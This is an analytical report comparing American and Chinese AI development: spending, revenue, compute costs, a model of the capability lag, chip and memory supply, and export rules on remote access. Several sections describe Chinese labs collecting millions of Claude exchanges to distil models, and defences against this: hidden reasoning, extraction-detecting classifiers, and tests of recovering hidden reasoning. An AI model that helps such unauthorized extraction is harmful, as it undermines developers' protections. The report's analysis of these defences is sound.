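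Capital expenditure leaves out much of the spending on rented compute. ByteDance leases nearly all its data centres, so the cost of building them appears in other companies' accounts. Tencent paid 86 billion yuan in advance for compute in the third quarter, more than its whole capital expenditure for the quarter. Those payments reduced its free cash flow, roughly the cash left from its business after capital expenditure, from plus 16.9 billion yuan to minus 69.1 billion. American laboratories also rent on a large scale. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same three months, more than Alibaba's capital expenditure.

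Many companies on both sides now invest more than their businesses bring in. Oracle and the four large American companies spent $556.9 billion from January to September, while their operations generated $542.9 billion, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*. The shortfall is proportionally larger at Alibaba, which invested 50.5 billion yuan in the third quarter while its operations brought in 15.7 billion. In August it raised about $10 billion by selling shares. Its chief executive has since said it may lower its investment plan because of changes in other countries' rules on compute, according to 饶 (2026), *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*.

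ByteDance can probably pay for more of its spending from profits. Its profit was about $50 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg, and $20 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. Both figures come from unnamed sources.

### Revenue

In October 2026 Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. It sorts the Chinese companies' income into five streams:

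- Consumer apps, such as chatbots. Few Chinese users pay for them.
- Model access, where other companies pay to use a model through their own software, usually by the token.
- Enterprise and government solutions, meaning projects and systems for particular customers.
- Licensing fees for the right to use a model.
- Indirect income, when AI helps a company sell cloud services or advertising.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue (the current rate of income extended to a full year) rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. If the six Chinese companies together earn 10% of the August figure, their revenue is about $10 billion a year.

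But the ratio depends on what counts as AI revenue. 饶 reports that Alibaba alone sold 17.9 billion yuan of "AI-related products" in the third quarter, a rate of about $10.7 billion a year. Much of this is cloud computing for other companies, including AI laboratories that train and run their own models. Epoch AI's 10% probably excludes some of these sales or refers to an earlier period. Indirect income is even harder to measure. Tencent's advertising revenue rose 19% to 43 billion yuan. The company says AI has improved its choice of advertisements, but it would have sold most of that advertising without AI.

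American developers earn money more directly from their models than Chinese developers do. According to Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money*, companies abroad commonly charge for subscriptions and model access, while companies in China attract users with free or cheap products and then earn from cloud services, projects and computing. Chinese companies earned little from consumers in an older ranking of AI apps. The highest-placed Chinese developer, Glority, was 20th, with an estimated $173 million a year from apps including one that identifies plants, according to The Star's *Chinese AI app startups lag behind US peers in making money* (2025).

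Open weights also limit what a developer can charge. Any cloud company with enough chips can usually download an open model, run it for customers and keep the money. The original developer can sell its own service, but customers can go elsewhere if it charges much more than the cost of running the model. Liao therefore asks in *China AI System #4* whether the profit will go to the company that made the model or the one that runs it for customers. Alibaba can still earn money indirectly from an open model by selling the computing needed to run it. A start-up without a cloud business has fewer ways to recover its costs.

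Heavy use can increase losses. Alibaba's laboratory and AI apps brought in 4.4 billion yuan last quarter and lost 10.5 billion, three times the loss of a year earlier, partly because running its Qwen app cost more. They spent about 3.4 yuan for each yuan they earned. Alibaba's cloud business made a profit of 8.8 billion yuan. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies (BOFIT), reports that Chinese models processed about 140 trillion tokens a day in March, more than a thousand times as many as in early 2024, but describes the industry's profitability as weak because companies that give models away are counting on future income.

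### Venture funding

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI took 67.3% of the world's AI venture funding in the first quarter of 2026, about $172 billion out of $255.5 billion, according to PitchBook figures in Lee. All Chinese AI start-ups raised just over 110 billion yuan ($16.2 billion), less than a tenth of what those three companies raised. The ratio is rough because the two figures come from different datasets, and a few huge rounds can make the gap in a single quarter larger than usual. But Stanford's count of all private AI investment in 2025 shows a larger gap, with $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China.

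Lee attributes the gap mainly to expected returns. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can sell the output of a new data centre worldwide, but China's big technology companies earn 90 to 95% of their revenue at home, where developers keep undercutting one another. Export controls also deter spending, because a Chinese company with an American-sized budget still could not buy the same chips. Even some Chinese suppliers depend on American demand. InnoLight, which makes the optical parts that connect servers, earned nearly 95% of its revenue abroad in the first half of 2026. Its foreign sales more than tripled, while its sales in mainland China rose by 8%.

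These reasons reinforce one another. A start-up with little revenue struggles to raise money for compute, and without compute it can neither serve many customers nor train a model they will pay extra for. By contrast, American laboratories' rapid revenue growth has attracted more investment.

American investors have become more cautious, though. The four large companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value after the third-quarter results, according to Finance.ua. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* cites a November survey in which 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the biggest spenders on data centres to announce a cut within six months.

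### State money

The Chinese state plays a larger part in financing AI than the American government does, but its contribution is hard to measure. It takes three main forms:

- Guidance funds are state-backed funds that buy stakes in companies and try to bring in private investors. In 2025 China launched a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, about $9 billion.
- Subsidies from regional governments include cheap land, access to renewable electricity, tax breaks and money for infrastructure, as Crowdfund Insider reports.
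- Computing vouchers cover part of a company's bill for rented compute. They are most useful to start-ups and other small companies that cannot buy their own chips.

Beijing is reportedly also considering a national network of AI data centres that would cost about two trillion yuan over five years, or about $60 billion a year. That is a little less than Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together will probably invest in 2026. The plan was still being developed when Lee described it.

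All these amounts are announced sums, and neither Lee nor Crowdfund Insider reports how much has been paid out. A fund's size is the most it can invest, usually over several years. Even if the national fund spent its full 60 billion yuan in one year, it would add only about 6% to the $142 billion that the four technology companies may invest. Subsidies are also hard to add to company spending, because cheap land or a tax break lowers a company's costs without appearing as a payment.

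Lee cites a Brookings count of about $7.2 billion allocated to US federal AI contracts up to March 2026. This figure isn't comparable with the Chinese fund, because a contract pays for a product or service, whereas a fund buys a share of a company. Lee also doubts that public money can solve the industry's main commercial problem, because the state can finance data centres but can't guarantee that customers will pay to use them.

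### What a dollar buys in China

The AI Futures Project tentatively estimated in 2025 that compute cost Chinese companies about 60% more than it would have without American sanctions. In July 2026, Goldman Sachs estimated that Chinese chips require two to four times as much capital expenditure as imported ones for the same compute, according to 聯合新聞網.

Suppose a company has $10 billion to spend on compute and one H100-equivalent costs $30,000 in America, including its share of the building. The $30,000 is a round number for illustration, and the table assumes that Chinese companies would pay the same without sanctions.

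compute bought = money spent ÷ cost per H100-equivalent

| Case | Cost per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents for $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| America | $30,000 | 333,000 |
| China, at 60% more | $48,000 | 208,000 |
| China, Chinese chips only, at two to four times the cost | $60,000–120,000 | 83,000–167,000 |
| Huawei's Horinger site | $79,000 | 127,000 |

The last row uses Epoch AI's figures for Horinger, $6.4 billion for about 81,000 H100-equivalents. The result falls within Goldman's range, which makes the range more believable. However, the match depends on the assumed American price.

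If Chinese companies pay 60% more per unit of compute, a five-to-one Western lead in spending becomes an eight-to-one lead in new compute, and a seven-to-one lead becomes more than 11 to one. The real ratio is uncertain because companies also spend on other things and Chinese companies use a mix of imported, rented and domestic chips.

Chinese companies save on land, construction and labour, and a data centre costs much less per megawatt in China. But Goldman found that Chinese chips deliver only 10 to 30% as much computing per watt as imported ones. Even at 30%, the same compute needs more than three times the power. If a data centre cost half as much per megawatt in China, the building needed for the same compute would still cost about two-thirds more. Chips and other equipment also make up most of the total cost. About 65% of Google's investment in technical infrastructure last quarter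 went to servers and networking.

The average cost may now rise. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets from Nvidia to Chinese chips because of Washington's November limits on overseas rentals, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and may shift up to half of that. Goldman estimates that the shifted money would buy between a quarter and half as much compute as it would if spent on Nvidia chips.

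### Researchers and their pay

AI researchers earn much less in China. Fortune (2026) puts the average pay of an AI engineer there at about 402,000 yuan, or $57,000 by its conversion. Qian says leading Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do.

Chinese laboratories' lower salaries do not make up for their more expensive compute, because salaries are a small part of a leading laboratory's budget. The AI Futures Project reported that OpenAI spent six times as much on compute as on labour. Suppose an American laboratory spends $6 billion on compute and $1 billion on staff. If compute costs 60% more in China, as estimated, a Chinese competitor with the same compute and number of staff would spend $9.6 billion on compute and about $0.1 billion on staff. Its total bill would be $9.7 billion instead of $7 billion.

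China produces one and a half to two times as many PhDs in AI-relevant fields as the United States, according to Fortune. But its laboratories are small. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic.

Many of the best Chinese researchers also work in America, where they made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in 2025, by Qian's figures. Some prominent people have returned, including Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist. But the study of 100 researchers who had already moved to the United States suggests that they are exceptions, since 87 stayed at American institutions. That study can't show whether more young researchers now choose to stay in China from the start. DeepSeek's success suggests that a Chinese company can do well with people trained in China.

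Pay is not the only reason researchers prefer American laboratories. Qian argues that a shortage of compute leaves researchers in China less free to try new ideas, which higher salaries would not solve. Even so, Chinese companies are trying to improve their offers. ByteDance plans to give staff in its AI division 300 million shares tied to the value of its AI business, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance plans US$6 billion buyback at US$400 billion valuation*.

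## Why far less compute gives a lag of only months

Leading American laboratories have perhaps 16 times as much compute as leading Chinese ones. On past trends, that alone should put Chinese models more than a year behind, yet on most tests the lag is about six months. Distillation is the best-documented reason the lag is shorter than expected. But there is no good measurement of how much it adds to a frontier model, and several other causes could explain part of the same effect.

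### From a compute ratio to a lag

Effective compute is the number of operations spent on training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Each time developers multiply it by a given factor, capability rises by roughly the same amount:

capability = a + b × ln(E)

Here E is effective compute, and a and b are constants. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g every year, and the follower always has 1/R as much. The follower is L years behind if the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of R in L years:

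g^L = R, so L = ln(R) ÷ ln(g)

With a compute ratio of R = 16 and annual growth in effective compute of g = 13, the lag is 2.77 ÷ 2.56 = 1.08 years, or 13 months. With g = 5, it is about 21 months. The lag is short because at g = 13 a developer's effective compute grows 16-fold in little more than a year. At that growth rate, doubling the ratio to 32 would add only about three months.

| Compute ratio R | Where it comes from | Lag if g = 13 | Lag if g = 5 |
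|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Leading American company against a pooled Chinese project, in the AI Futures Project's scenario | 3 months | 5 months |
| 5 | The two countries' totals, including Chinese rentals abroad | 7.5 months | 12 months |
| 16 | Leading laboratories | 13 months | 21 months |
| 20 | American rivals against DeepSeek, as Liang Wenfeng claims | 14 months | 22 months |

The ratio between the countries' totals gives about the right lag at g = 13, but no laboratory can use its country's whole stock.

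The value of g is the yearly growth in training compute multiplied by the yearly improvement in algorithms. Between GPT-4 and Grok 4, training compute grew 24-fold in 28 months, or about 3.9-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of how fast algorithms improve, from 2.8-fold to 4-fold a year. These rates put g between 11 and 16, and the lag at 12 to 14 months.

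g could be lower because some improvements work only at large scale. Earlier research found that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main innovations in small training runs for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, those innovations accounted for less than a 100-fold gain, or about 1.5 times a year. At that rate, g falls to about six and the expected lag rises to 19 months. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also separates advances that help at every scale from those that help mainly as compute increases. A developer with fewer chips gains less from advances of the second kind, even if it knows exactly how they work.

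The logarithm in the first equation matters less than it seems. The lag would be the same under any rule by which equal effective compute gives equal capability. The result does depend on three other assumptions:

- The ratio between two laboratories' total compute is also the ratio between the training runs of their best models.
- Both sides have equally good algorithms and data at any given time.
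- The ratio has been stable. If the American advantage has grown recently, today's Chinese models still reflect an earlier, smaller gap.

### The estimate that distillation halves the lag

The Institute for Progress (IFP) used this kind of reasoning to estimate how much Chinese developers gain from distillation. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, IFP calculated an expected lead of about 13 months from the 16-to-one compute ratio, which includes compute rented abroad, and the past relation between compute and capability. It then estimated that distillation shortens this lead by about 6.5 months, leaving a lag close to the measured one.

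At g = 13, effective compute grows fourfold in 6.5 months. Distillation would therefore have to help a Chinese lab as much as quadrupling its compute would.

IFP calibrated its estimate on scarce evidence, including experiments with R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model of January 2025. DeepSeek distilled R1 by training smaller models on 800,000 examples that R1 had generated, about four billion tokens. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, shows that the gains were uneven. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the distilled models needed orders of magnitude less pre-training compute than models trained without distillation, but on GPQA, a set of science questions, they needed only several times less. The smallest distilled model scored 84% on MATH, against R1's 97%, but only 29% on the harder AIME problems, on which R1 scored 80%. An estimate calibrated on MATH alone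 would make distillation look far more powerful than one calibrated on a range of tests.

These experiments also differ from the case IFP wants to explain. DeepSeek was copying its own model into much smaller ones, whereas a Chinese laboratory near the frontier wants to improve a very large model using a competitor's. Small models have more to learn from a strong one, so their gains may overstate the benefit to a large model.

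Ho looked for broader evidence. Olmo 3, an open model, matched or beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, using distillation among other techniques. OpenAI's "mini" models, distilled from larger ones, probably have several times fewer parameters and do only slightly worse on many tests, though much worse on some. From such cases Ho tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce compute several-fold, but probably not tenfold. A factor of four is consistent with this, but the agreement isn't independent confirmation, because Ho and IFP both relied on the R1 experiments.

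Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington similarly estimates that without distillation the gap, now three to six months, could almost double, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

The close match between IFP's estimate and the measured lag is a reason for caution. If distillation accounts for the whole 6.5-month gap between the expected and measured lags, then cheaper data, better methods and the other advantages of coming second have no net effect. If they do shorten the lag, either distillation shortens it by less than 6.5 months or the expected lag is longer than 13 months.

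### What is known about distillation

Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and the neutral definition Toner (2026) gave in testimony to the US Senate covers this too. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

Distillation saves compute because a model needs less of it to learn from a good answer than to find one. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. American companies now use more than half of their compute for this and related methods, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. A competitor that has the successful answers can train on them and skip part of the trial and error.

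Anthropic has twice published figures on how much Chinese companies collected from its Claude models, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) and in a September report described by ChinaTalk and Hindustan Times.

| Company | Disclosed | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading answers for reinforcement learning |
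| Moonshot | February 2026 | over 3.4 million | Use of tools and computers, coding, vision |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | 151 million | Software engineering and long tasks |
| Five Chinese companies together | September 2026 | over 180 million in five months | – |

Epoch AI estimates how much training data these exchanges yielded by assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange. MiniMax would then have collected at least 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used in the R1 experiments and enough to improve a model noticeably. DeepSeek would have collected only about 1.5 billion, so the exchanges Anthropic found can't explain much of its progress.

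Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training its next model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within a day. This is good evidence that MiniMax valued the data, but it doesn't show how much the data improved the finished model. Anthropic says that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but doesn't estimate the effect in months. It identified who ran the campaigns from technical records that outsiders cannot examine, although other companies confirmed some of its findings.

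Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their gains, according to Tom's Hardware. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by Khaleej Times, reports that American officials complained about distillation to Chinese regulators in July. The regulators called it a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) also describes the practice as widely accepted in the industry. These replies mostly concern whether distillation is legitimate and leave open how much it helps.

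In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026), Sokhansanj wants policymakers to answer that question before they add restrictions. A developer at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs, gives a technical reason for doubt in the post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026). The developer says that distilled data mostly prepares a model for reinforcement learning, and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning itself, on tasks whose answers a program can check. Ho agrees that Chinese laboratories still have to do this training themselves.

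The same post argues that laboratories distil mainly because it is cheaper and easier than hiring human experts to write the data. China has plenty of such experts, so if Chinese laboratories lost access to American models, they could still get the data but would pay more for some of it. This is a problem for any estimate that compares distillation with having no substitute.

The lag also does not follow the volume of data in any simple way. According to Epoch AI, it averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025, before Anthropic reported any of these campaigns. Anthropic's second report described more than ten times the volume of its first, but the lag did not shrink to match. Better detection may explain some of the increase, and some earlier Chinese models probably learned from other American companies' models. Researchers who compare the words and phrases that models tend to use have found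 signs that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. Ho is unsure how much weight such evidence deserves.

A teacher model's value also changes over time. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* described Claude Opus 4.6 as a much more useful teacher than earlier versions of Claude, because no other model was quite as good at carrying out tasks with tools. It predicted that this advantage would fade within months as other models caught up.

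ChinaTalk notes that China seems to have copied most in coding, where it is also closest to the United States. Kimi K3's test results fit this well, since it was near the frontier in coding but far behind in research mathematics. But code is also easy to check by running it, so a laboratory that relied on its own reinforcement learning would probably make fast progress in coding too.

### Other ways of learning from the leader

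ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider close behind another faces less wind resistance. Distillation is one form of drafting. A trailing developer can also read about new methods, hire people who have used them, and avoid approaches that have already failed.

Data and training environments also get cheaper. An environment is a set of tasks with a program that checks the results. Leading laboratories pay a premium for new ones, which suppliers often sell more widely a few months later at a much lower price. ChinaTalk gives the example of two identical laboratories, one of which waits and pays a tenth as much. The one that waits gets the same training and can spend the savings on something else. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that drafting as a whole is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months.

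The 13-month figure already includes the benefit of shared methods, because the lag formula assumes that both sides have the same algorithms at the same time. If algorithms improved threefold each year and Chinese laboratories learned of each advance six months late, their algorithms would be 1.7 times less efficient and the expected lag would rise to about 15.5 months. Published research and staff moving between laboratories help keep the expected lag at 13 months, so they cannot also explain why the actual lag is shorter, but cheaper data can.

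Copying a method also takes time. Ho gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team built a similar program within seven months, with few public details and perhaps half the compute. Their program scored 80% on the standard test, against AlphaFold's 90%. Even a laboratory that understood a new method on the day of its release would need months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so they evidently can't get everything they need from others' results.

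American laboratories copy as well. Ho has heard, without confirmation, that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's first reasoning method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it.

### Chinese gains in efficiency

DeepSeek's best-known methods reduce the work of running and training a model. Multi-head latent attention compresses the data a model stores about the text so far, so each chip needs less memory per user. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers the same question several times and the training program grades each answer against the others. This removes the need for the second large network that older methods trained to do the grading. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says that Chinese laboratories lead the world in efficiency research.

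The most famous evidence for this is DeepSeek's claim that it trained a model for about $6 million. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes that American companies were then spending tens of millions, and that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value in a day. The $6 million figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model on which it built R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours on H800 chips by an assumed rent of two dollars an hour, which gives $5.6 million. The report says this covers only the final training of V3 and excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and does not reflect what DeepSeek paid for its chips.

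The number of hours is nevertheless believable. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, those hours come to 4 × 10²⁴ operations, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for R1. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for OpenAI's o1, which R1 approached on some benchmarks, is ten times higher. DeepSeek did economise, but comparing $6 million with an American laboratory's whole budget greatly exaggerates its savings.

Efficiency shortens the lag only if the follower becomes more efficient than the leader. If both adopt a method that halves the compute needed to train a model, the leader keeps the same proportional advantage. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American laboratories can use them.

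Ho sees no reason to expect laboratories with little compute to find better algorithms faster. Like Anthropic, he points out that finding them takes experiments, which use most of a laboratory's research compute. Some of the best ideas also help more at large scale. Richer laboratories can attract stronger researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior staff about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after allowing for lower prices in China. The largest advances, including reasoning models and modern language models based on the transformer design, came from Google and OpenAI.

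Ho also gives the best argument for the other side. A failed experiment costs more when training runs are huge, so rich laboratories may stick to proven methods, while a shortage of chips pushes others to risk trying ideas that save compute. DeepSeek's record supports this to some extent. Ho's list of major advances is also short, and American companies now publish much less than they did when Google introduced the transformer in 2017, so outsiders cannot fairly compare the number of inventions on each side. On present evidence, Chinese ingenuity is a better explanation of how laboratories cope with few chips than of why they trail by six months instead of 13.

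### Concentrated chips and early releases

A laboratory can partly offset a small stock of chips by using a larger share of it to train its best model. RAND made this point about China as a whole, but it also applies to single companies. If a Chinese laboratory used four times as large a share of its compute on its best model as an American one did, the ratio of 16 to one would fall to four to one. The expected lag would then be 6.5 months without any distillation.

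Chinese companies seem to feel the shortage most when they serve customers. In 2025 Moonshot admitted that its new Kimi K2 was very slow, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid similar trouble, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. But MiniMax and Zhipu spend heavily on experiments, which suggests that Chinese companies don't concentrate their compute on final runs to an extreme degree. Comparing R1 with o1 suggests a training compute ratio of about ten to one, which at g = 13 would mean a lag of 11 months. Concentrating compute on final runs might therefore explain two of the missing months, though this estimate relies on a single pair of models and a guess about one of them.

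Release dates probably also make the lag between public models a month or two shorter than the lag between internal ones. ChinaTalk cites evidence that Chinese laboratories rush out their models while American ones wait, and it adds two months to the American lead for this reason. scaling01 adds one. This part of the gap comes from when models are released, so it doesn't need to be explained by how they are trained.

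At g = 13, concentration and early release would leave about three of the missing 6.5 months for distillation, cheaper data and any Chinese lead in efficiency. At g = 5, the expected lag is 21 months, and about nine months would remain for those three factors. IFP's 6.5 months is between these two remainders. Uncertainty about g affects the result more than anything Anthropic has disclosed about the volume of copying.

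ByteDance may provide a test of how much distillation matters. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, has reportedly banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Information reported that he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, quoted in AI Under Heaven, he also argued that copying Claude could at best narrow the gap and would hardly ever let ByteDance overtake it. If ByteDance's models now fall behind, despite its larger supply of chips, those of Chinese competitors that still distil, that would be strong evidence that distillation matters. If they keep up, ByteDance's extra compute could be the reason.

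## Whether the gap will widen or narrow by 2030

Chinese models will probably fall further behind in 2027. In November 2026 Washington restricted the overseas compute rentals that several Chinese developers use to train their best models, and Huawei can't yet make enough chips to replace them. Based on past trends, the loss of compute could lengthen the lag from six months to between nine and 11, and further if American companies also stop most distillation of their models. The outlook for 2030 is much less certain and depends on how quickly Chinese factories learn to make advanced memory and how strictly Washington enforces its rules.

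### Huawei's chips and the memory they need

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much faster, Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's in H100-equivalents, or 6% at the extremes of the confidence intervals. McGuire forecast the same 4% a year earlier.

The main limit on Huawei at present is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes in stacks of chips. In late 2024, just before American controls on HBM took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks. Huawei used much of its share in 2025, and Epoch AI assumes that it will use the rest in 2026. Little of Huawei's output in 2026 relies on Chinese HBM:

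| Huawei chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of running a model, when the chip processes the user's input. This stage takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched from memory, so slow memory slows it less. Generating the answer requires faster memory, and Huawei saves its HBM for the chips used for that stage.

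If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI estimates that it would make about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, when Nvidia could make nearly 100 million. The gap has two parts:

gap in compute = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM

For 2026 this gives 73 × 2.7, or about 200 to one, counting only the Huawei chips with Chinese HBM. For 2028 it gives 11 × 9, or about 100 to one. The ratio falls because the memory shortage eases, but Nvidia's growing lead in computing per gigabyte partly offsets this. SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's processors, has no extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and Nvidia's supplier TSMC fits about twice as many transistors into the same area. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

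The 1% figure slightly understates China's position. Other Chinese chip designers will probably take about a third of the HBM from CXMT, China's largest memory maker, which might bring the national total to 1.5% of Nvidia's output. Huawei alone would reach 3.2% when measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for serving customers. Hindustan Times reports that the bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. That is compatible with Epoch AI's forecast, because the domestic share also rises when China imports fewer chips.

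Epoch AI also estimated what it would take to change its forecast. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese factories in 2028, for over $40 billion, it would still produce 11% as much compute as Nvidia. If Chinese memory production expanded very fast, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is less than a fifth of Nvidia's likely output in 2028, but at least six times the compute inside China at the end of 2025. China could therefore have plenty of chips for a few very large training runs and still be far behind in total compute.

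That expansion is far from certain. Hindustan Times reports that CXMT has started making HBM3, a type of memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but that only a fifth of its output is usable.

Huawei's long-term plan, "LogicFolding", is to stack two or more layers of processor circuits. By 2031 it hopes to match the transistor density of a far more advanced factory process. It will start with phone chips, because small chips contain fewer defects. At a defect rate that leaves 70% of phone chips usable, only 12% of the largest AI processors would work. A two-layer stack needs both layers to work, so about 1% of stacks would be usable. Huawei plans its first stacked AI chip for 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

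Software is another obstacle. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. More use by Chinese laboratories should help Huawei find and fix such faults. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

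### Access to American chips

The quickest way for China to ease its chip shortage would be to import Nvidia's H200, which Washington has approved for sale. But Beijing has in effect blocked imports so that companies will buy Chinese chips, according to Hindustan Times. Dealers reportedly hold large numbers of H200s in Hong Kong, and Beijing could let some in if the shortage became too severe.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 has made renting harder by extending the export controls from chips to the use of chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's export control bureau says the rule is meant to stop companies from using rentals to get round the limits on chip sales (BIS, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to National Law Review's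 *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

An H100 has about 15,800 of these units (1,980 trillion operations a second, times eight bits), so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At the sustained speed assumed earlier for GPT-4, that many chips would take more than two years to train the model. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips for small experiments, but not for a flagship model.

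The rule also covers rentals through middlemen, and chips already in a data centre if the operator starts renting them to Chinese customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule applies when someone else uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, unless the buyer is headquartered in America, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

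Existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, and BIS will decide case by case, so the rule may turn out milder than it looks. Its legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules, and had supported a bill to extend its powers.

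The first signs that the rule is having an effect come from unnamed sources. Zhipu's GLM-5.5, planned for November, is behind schedule, and one source told Reuters that the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule was only a week old when Reuters reported this, so it probably does not explain the whole delay. A person familiar with Moonshot said that the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report of spare computing capacity in Asia, as one would expect if Chinese customers were leaving.

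IFP estimates that rentals supply nearly a quarter of China's compute, Hindustan Times reports. By the lag formula, losing that quarter would add only one to two months to China's lag. But some companies will lose much more than others. Triolo says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other developers do. A laboratory that lost three-quarters of its training compute would fall at least six months further behind. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips that would offset some of the loss, and middlemen may find capacity in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

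Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates how two American policies would change the ratio between the compute in the United States and all the compute available to Chinese companies. Under the first, President Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent compute from large American cloud providers. Under the second, Washington enforces its limits on rentals, stops most smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

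| Policy | Ratio in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking expands quickly | 2030, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals | 7 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 17 to 1 |

Rhodium Group puts the ratio at about six to one in 2027 without strict enforcement. If the ratio between leading laboratories changes in proportion, a rise to 12 to one would add three months to the lag if effective compute grows 13-fold a year, or five months if it grows fivefold. A six-month lag would then become nine to 11 months. By 2030 it could be as long as 11 to 14 months at a ratio of 17 to one, or as short as one to three months at three to one. Rhodium Group thinks Washington will most likely follow neither policy consistently.

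### Defences against distillation

American companies began to protect their models' outputs more seriously in 2026. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI now hide the full reasoning a model writes before its answer, use classifiers to detect attempts to extract it, and check any reasoning that customers send back to the model. Anthropic says early evidence suggests a 90–99% fall in the data that distillers collect. OpenAI says its testers trying to recover hidden reasoning used to succeed 54% of the time and now succeed less than 1%.

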